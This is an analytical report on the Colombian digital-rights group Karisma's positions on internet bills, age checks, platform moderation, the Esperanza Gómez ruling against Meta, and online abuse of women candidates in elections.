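MinTIC wrote Senate Bill 193 of 2025 to help poorer households get affordable fixed internet at home on fair terms. The bill classified fixed internet as an essential public service. Karisma called the bill's aim praiseworthy, but in its *Comentarios PL 193/25 senado* it objected mainly to three articles that gave the state new powers over companies and content.

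**Article 10** expanded MinTIC's inspection and control powers, including the power to take over a company. Karisma accepted that a supervisor of a public service needs strong powers, but it thought the public services authority should have them, not the ministry that makes policy. It was also unclear from the text whether MinTIC could use them only to keep people connected or also to control content. A takeover may be reasonable when a provider's failure threatens to leave a town without internet, but the power would be dangerous if MinTIC could use it against a social network over its users' posts.

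**Article 11** required "digital intermediary service providers" to cooperate with administrative and judicial orders to supply information and block content. Providers also had to protect users from "harmful" content and combat disinformation. The bill defined neither term, set out no procedure, and did not name the authority that could order a removal.

If a newspaper reported a leaked estimate of a government programme's cost and the responsible minister called it disinformation, a platform would not know whether article 11 required it to act. MinTIC might settle the matter later in a regulation or while deciding on a penalty. Karisma argued that only a law can set limits on expression, so Congress could not leave the definition to MinTIC. This is its strongest objection to the bill, because it holds even if the ministry would have used the power sensibly.

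Article 12 created a compulsory register of intermediaries, including online platforms and companies that transmit, store or temporarily copy data. MinTIC described the register as informational. Karisma objected that the bill did not explain what companies had to report or how the state would use the information. It also warned of excessive surveillance and new costs for small community networks.

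The register is easier to defend than the duties in article 11. An authority that wants to enforce a court order needs to know whom to contact, and a list of large companies and their legal representatives would not threaten anyone's privacy. But the bill set no limits on who would be listed or what data the register would hold, and Karisma's criticism applies to a register of that kind.

Karisma proposed that a law on intermediaries classify them by their role in the internet's infrastructure and by their size, using measures such as revenue and number of users. The law could then require more of a global social network than of a volunteer-run forum, and it would not require a connection provider to remove posts it does not store. Karisma thereby accepted heavier duties for large platforms, which partly answers the complaint that its position protects them. It did not say which duties each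 group should have.

The bill came from MinTIC alone. On 5 August 2025 the Colombian Internet Governance Forum, where companies, officials, academics and civil society discuss internet policy, asked the ministry to share the text before filing it. Karisma asked Congress to shelve the bill. Its outcome is unclear.

### The 2025 children's law

In 2025 Karisma also commented on House Bill 210 of 2024 (Senate Bill 83 of 2023), which aimed to create healthy and safe digital environments for children. The two chambers were still reconciling their versions on 18 June, according to Gaceta del Congreso's *Enmienda al informe de conciliación del Proyecto de Ley número 210* (2025). The president signed the bill in July as Law 2489 of 2025, and the dispute moved to the decree that would implement it. MinTIC's *Reglamentación Ley 2489 de 2025* proposed content labels and age checks to protect children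 from unsuitable material.

MinTIC opened a draft of the decree for comment on 31 December 2025. Karisma, FLIP, El Veinte and the legal research centre Dejusticia responded in *Comentarios decreto reglamentario Ley 2489 de 2025* (2026). They objected to a system that would label content by risk, using broad categories such as sexuality, violence and dangerous behaviour. Automated tools might treat a lesson on contraception as sexual content and show it to fewer people. The draft made an exception for sensitive material that was educational, but the creator would have to prove that the exception applied. MinTIC would also have written the protocols for platforms to moderate or remove content, which the organisations said should be set out in a law.

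In 2021 Karisma told Congress to think about risks instead of harmful content, but in 2026 it criticised a risk-based model for displacing one based on rights. Its position seems to have shifted, unless "risk" means different things in the two cases. Karisma supports managing risks through education and product design, but it opposes sorting lawful speech into risk categories. In the 2026 comments, the organisations also asked for stronger rules on addictive design, such as endless scrolling and persistent notifications, which a platform can switch off for children without judging what any post says.

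### Age limits and age checks

Another proposal, Senate Bill 261 of 2024 (later House Bill 478), would have restricted access to the platforms themselves by prohibiting children under 14 from opening social media accounts without permission from a parent or guardian. MinTIC's *Ministerio TIC respalda Proyecto de Ley para regular el uso de redes* (2024) announced the ministry's support, and Radiónica's *Proyecto de Ley para regular el uso de redes sociales* reported the argument that early exposure could increase anxiety and depression.

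According to Observatorio Legislativo CELE, the Senate approved the bill on 11 December 2024 under the leadership of the right-wing party Centro Democrático. The bill had reached its second debate in the House by June 2025, according to the Cámara de Representantes' *Informe de ponencia para segundo debate al Proyecto de Ley número 478* (2025). It is unclear whether the bill passed.

Any minimum age for social media requires platforms to find out how old their users are. Karisma's 2026 comments on the draft decree address this problem but take no position on a minimum age itself. The draft required "reasonable" ways to determine age but did not prohibit intrusive ones. Karisma and its partners warned that companies would ask for identity documents, scan faces or infer age from behaviour to avoid penalties. Adults would have to prove their age too, and a leak could expose their identities.

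The organisations described a less intrusive design from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. A trusted third party checks a person's age and issues a proof, which the website accepts without learning who the person is. This separates a person's identity from the sites they visit, the two pieces of information that are most dangerous together. The design still requires a third party that people trust with their documents, and it does not stop an older sibling from lending a proof to a child.

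The organisations argued that age checks can fail, citing errors in facial age estimation on the gaming platform Roblox and a market in accounts that had already passed the check. They also said that Australia's controls had produced a black market in identities, although the news story they linked to was about scams the ban could encourage. These examples show that some children get around the checks, but not how many stay off the platforms because of them. A legislator would need to know that to weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy.

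## What does Karisma ask of platforms, including during elections?

Karisma asks platforms to tell people what they removed and why, to hear appeals in the user's own language, and to publish enough data for outsiders to check their decisions. It does not, however, want the law to punish a platform for a user's post.

Most of these demands date from Fundación Karisma's January 2018 submission to the United Nations rapporteur David Kaye, which included two examples from Facebook. A lesbian-feminist online radio station lost its page several times after groups of users, mostly men, reported it, apparently for fun or out of hatred. The station moved its broadcasts elsewhere and limited its audience to avoid more blocks. In the other case, a journalist posted a screenshot of abusive sexual messages a man had sent her. Facebook removed it for breaking its harassment rules and stopped her from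 posting for a few hours.

Karisma asked companies to show users the complaint against them, restore wrongly removed posts quickly, and publish rules and help pages in the languages people speak. Yeimis Echeverry, the football fan whom Twitter suspended over a copyright complaint, could not understand what had happened because the notices were in English.

It also wanted transparency reports to cover complaints from other users as well as government requests, including how many companies received, on what grounds, and how many they accepted. Karisma had noticed that figures on copyright appeals could mislead because platforms left out appeals they had rejected as incomplete. If 100 people appeal and a platform rejects 80 of the forms as incomplete, then restores 15 of the other 20 posts, it can report a success rate of 75%, although only 15 of the 100 people got their posts back.

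Karisma preferred open audits of automated moderation. Its second choice was an independent audit by academics or technical specialists, which a company could accept more easily because it would not show spammers how to avoid detection. Karisma also wanted to know which languages human moderators speak, where they come from and how companies train them.

### What Colombian users told Karisma

Karisma admitted in 2018 that it had done little research on social networks. *Content Moderation and Local Stakeholders in Colombia* (Botero Cabrera, Moreno Arocha and Diaz, 2024), a study for the free-expression group Article 19, filled part of this gap. It drew on 23 interviews and five written contributions. Participants included civil society groups, journalists, academics, and staff of Meta, Google and X (formerly Twitter), while MinTIC sent only written comments.

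Interviewees complained that they could not predict what a platform would remove and that platforms often ignored appeals. The most used platforms had already published their community standards in Spanish, but users still had to navigate many separate policies, including 26 on TikTok alone.

Several complaints were that platforms had ignored context when they removed posts exposing police abuse during unrest, censored slurs in protest chants, and banned groups that were negotiating peace with the government. A global rule against armed groups can prevent Colombians from hearing one side of a peace negotiation, even if the rule seems sensible elsewhere.

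The study also found that Colombian authorities had asked platforms, without a legal basis, to remove posts for breaking the platforms' own rules. This avoids the three-part test, because the authority does not have to point to a law or convince a judge. The public cannot easily find out which authorities make these requests. Meta reported restricting 1,078 items under Colombian law between July 2017 and June 2022, but that figure does not include removals under its own rules.

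These interviews are good evidence of the kinds of problems people face, but not of how common those problems are. People with a grievance are more likely to answer, and the researchers also circulated their survey through Karisma's social media accounts.

In 2025 Karisma made the argument about context to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, in a case about a post targeting a human rights defender in Peru. Moreno and Moreno, writing for Karisma, asked Meta to treat defenders as high-risk users in certain places or during crises, and to examine veiled threats against them more closely. "Take care on your way home" is usually friendly, but it can be a threat to an activist whose colleagues have been murdered. They cited Karisma research in which half of the defenders reported threats through social media.

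Local organisations in Meta's Trusted Partners programme, which lets members refer dangerous posts directly to the company, would supply the context. Members had complained that decisions were opaque and slow, so Karisma asked Meta to agree with them on how it would handle referrals. Karisma also wanted Meta to keep copies of deleted threats as evidence for later trials. It did not say how long Meta should keep the copies or who could request them, although a government that persecutes activists might also try to obtain them.

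### Esperanza Gómez against Meta

On 16 May 2021 Instagram, which Meta owns, deactivated the account of Esperanza Gómez, a Colombian model and adult film actress with more than 5.4 million followers. It had already removed at least 17 of her posts for offering "adult sexual services". Gómez said the posts were photos of her in underwear, similar to those of other models whose accounts stayed online, and that Instagram was punishing her for work she did elsewhere. She asked Instagram about twenty times to restore the account, then filed a tutela. A judge in Cali rejected it twice.

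Karisma intervened when the case reached the Constitutional Court. According to the Court's ruling, *Sentencia T-256 de 2025* (2025), Karisma argued that a company may set its own rules but must respect human rights and take care to prevent abuses. It proposed applying the three-part test to Instagram's rules and asked the Court to consider the stigma women face for work they do off the platform. Karisma and El Veinte also gave an opinion on whether Colombian judges could hear the case, and rejected Meta's claim that it had been unable to take part in the Court's session with experts.

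Other experts disagreed. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, warned that legal limits on removing posts and accounts could leave even fewer voices online. The lawyer Francisco Reyes Villamizar saw the case as a contract dispute, in which users who break reasonable rules can expect to lose their accounts. That argument is weaker if the company applies its rules unequally, and Meta gave the Court no good reason for treating Gómez more harshly than influencers with similar or more explicit posts.

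On 12 June 2025 the Court ruled for Gómez, holding that Meta had violated her rights to free expression, due process, equality, work and choice of occupation. It applied the three-part test, as both Karisma and Observacom had proposed. For the first part, the Court examined Instagram's own rules instead of a law, and found some of the rules on implied sexual content too vague.

The ruling gave Karisma some of what it had long asked for, as the list of orders in Meta's *Colombian Constitutional Court* (2026) shows.

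| Karisma's demand | The Court's decision |
|---|---|
| Reasons and appeals | Ordered Meta to explain both to users in Colombia whose Instagram accounts it deletes |
| Clear rules in the local language | Ordered Meta to put its policies on nudity and sexual services in one place, in Spanish |
| Attention to context | Ordered Meta to apply its rules consistently and in context to Gómez's current account |
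| Data for each country | Invited Meta to publish regular reports on its decisions about Colombian users |
| Independent audits of automated systems | No order |

The Court did not restore the old account or award damages, but it said Gómez could seek compensation in the civil courts. The order on reasons and appeals covers only deleted accounts, so it would not help someone who lost a single post, like the journalist with the screenshot.

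On 6 April 2026 Meta published the Court's conclusions, as ordered, and announced that it had asked the full Court to annul the ruling. The outcome of that request is unclear. *Meta Submits a Report to the Constitutional Court Following the Ruling* (jhoanbaron, 2026) reported that Meta told the Court it had opened a channel for Colombian judicial notices, published guidance on contesting account closures and gathered its rules in one place. Meta did not confirm any regular reports on Colombian users. The article treats these reports as an obligation, but the Court only invited Meta to publish them. Without them, it is hard to tell whether people who follow the new guidance get an answer.

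The ruling's orders do not bind other companies. X suspended one of César Lorduy Maldonado's accounts without giving a specific reason, according to CELE. In May 2025 he asked X for the return of his verified account and a refund. X referred him to its complaints procedure, and he filed a tutela.

### Abuse of women candidates

Karisma's position is harder to maintain during elections, because it then also asks platforms to act against posts. UN Women commissioned Karisma and the Universidad del Rosario to study online abuse in the 2022 congressional elections. Fundación Karisma's *Acoso, soledad y desprestigio* (2023) examines the forms of abuse, its effects on candidates and where they could seek help. In focus groups and surveys that ONU Mujeres (2024) described, candidates spoke of "silencing", meaning attempts to stop them giving their views on social networks. The abuse also harmed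 the mental health of candidates and their teams.

In April 2023 Congress was debating a bill on violence against women in politics. Fundación Karisma (2023), with El Veinte, FLIP and others, told the House that women politicians face gender stereotypes when they report attacks, and that this violence had spread to social networks. The organisations also described the networks as public spaces where people debate and keep watch on those in power, so a law that protects women politicians from threats also has to leave voters free to criticise them, including by calling them corrupt.

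Statutory Law 2453 of 2025 covers the subject and explicitly includes digital violence. The Misión de Observación Electoral (MOE), a Colombian election monitoring group, recommended that parties add reporting procedures and protection measures to their own rules. The state was slow to organise its response. MOE (2026) welcomed the first session of a coordinating subcommission in July 2026, after that year's congressional and presidential elections.

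The first report from MonitorA Colombia, a project that tracks online abuse of women in politics, covered the congressional race. In *Primer reporte*, Hernandez, Maldonado and Sánchez Vargas (2026) started with all 1,165 women running for Congress and kept the 50 who had more than 1,000 followers on at least one network. They collected 59,564 comments from X and YouTube between 10 December 2025 and 11 February 2026. The Universidad del Rosario coordinated the research, and Karisma designed the system for classifying abuse.

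The researchers found that abuse often targeted a candidate's earlier career. Commenters told Leonor Espinosa, a well-known chef, that her place was in the kitchen. Most of the abusive comments about Deyci Alejandra Omaña were about her past in pornography rather than her proposals. Karisma had raised the same stigma in the Gómez case. Insults against right-wing women were mainly sexualised, while attacks on left-wing women mixed sexism with accusations of lying or betrayal. This contrast is tentative, because the researchers elsewhere described attacks on three right-wing candidates as mainly ideological.

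Researchers reached these findings by reading the candidates' accounts, because the software meant to classify violent comments was unfinished. A separate program rated 61% of the 55,041 comments left after data cleaning as positive and 34% as negative, but it measured tone rather than violence. It could count a sexual remark phrased as a compliment as positive, and fair criticism as negative.

Hernandez and colleagues also found that candidates with more followers received more intense and varied abuse. This does not confirm that platforms amplify violent speech, as they concluded, because a candidate with ten times as many followers will probably get more comments of every kind, even on a network that shows posts in chronological order. To test the claim, researchers would need to know how often the platform recommended abusive comments compared with others, and companies rarely disclose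 this data. The study also cannot show that women received more abuse than men, because it followed only women's accounts.

The researchers planned a second report, using the finished classifier, for after the 8 March vote, but it does not appear to be public. MOE and its partners monitored the presidential race separately. MOE's *Monitoreo de la conversación digital en Colombia* (2026) puts the share of posts with offensive or hateful speech based on gender at only 4.7%, though even a small share can drive a candidate offline if most of those posts are aimed at her.

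### False information in campaigns

Karisma's position on electoral disinformation is less developed. In 2018, a presidential election year, Kaye asked in a questionnaire how companies dealt with false news, but Karisma answered mainly with its research on internet providers. After the 2022 campaign, Botero Cabrera and colleagues called disinformation a real problem and cited warnings from the fact-checking organisation ColombiaCheck about manipulated videos. They noted that Colombian law does not define disinformation, and Karisma later criticised Bill 193 for not defining it either.

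Karisma's classification for MonitorA included false claims and fabricated images or recordings that damage a woman candidate's reputation. This category is easier to apply than a general rule against disinformation, because a fake video of a candidate has an identifiable victim who can often prove it is fake, whereas a misleading claim about the economy may be a matter of opinion.

MOE takes a broader view. Its *Informe para la Décimo Cuarta Comisión Nacional de Coordinación y Seguimiento* (2026) identified narratives in the 2026 presidential race that sought to discredit the electoral authorities, distort people's views of candidates and deepen polarisation. MOE also monitored campaigns' online advertising and called for an early, coordinated response from state institutions. IDEA Internacional's *Desinformación electoral en Colombia* (2026) lists weak control of campaign finance among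 the country's long-standing problems. Tracking who pays for advertisements helps strengthen that control, and officials can do it without deciding whether an advertisement is true.

Dejusticia joined Karisma in opposing MinTIC's plan to write moderation protocols for children's content. The objection would be stronger if a ministry wrote protocols for moderating election claims, because the government has an interest in who wins.

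### Can Karisma demand action and still oppose liability?

Karisma wants platforms to be responsible for how they moderate, but not for what each user writes. In the Gómez case it said companies had a duty to respect human rights, and in the July 2025 joint opinion it opposed making them monitor posts for gender-based violence. Platforms should therefore act on reported threats, explain their decisions and hear appeals, but not have to pay damages for every threat they miss. These positions are compatible because such duties give platforms no reason to delete posts needlessly.

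MonitorA also distinguishes between insults and attacks. Platforms should not automatically remove an insult such as "thief", which may express a suspicion of corruption. They should intervene against attacks that demean a candidate, such as sexual humiliation, racism or threats. But the list of attacks includes those on political ideology, which could cover ordinary campaigning. The project's word list also gives the feminine form of "thief" as an example of defamation, so a filter that relied on the list could flag criticism that the researchers want to protect.

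Hernandez and colleagues recommend that platforms detect coordinated attacks, sexualised abuse and threats earlier. At the scale of a national election, this would require automated scanning, but Karisma and its partners had warned that automated tools are bad at judging context. A platform could reduce the risk of mistakes by using software only to find possible attacks and having people who know Colombian politics decide what to remove.

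Courts can act when a platform does not. In November 2026 the Constitutional Court ordered a public apology, training on gender violence and the removal of 28 posts attacking women officials (Rodríguez, 2026, *Corte Constitucional puso límites a ataques contra funcionarias públicas en redes sociales*). An order for specific posts fits Karisma's preference for having judges rather than companies decide what is removed. But a candidate threatened in the last week of a campaign depends on the platform's willingness to act, because even a ruling within two weeks would come too late.
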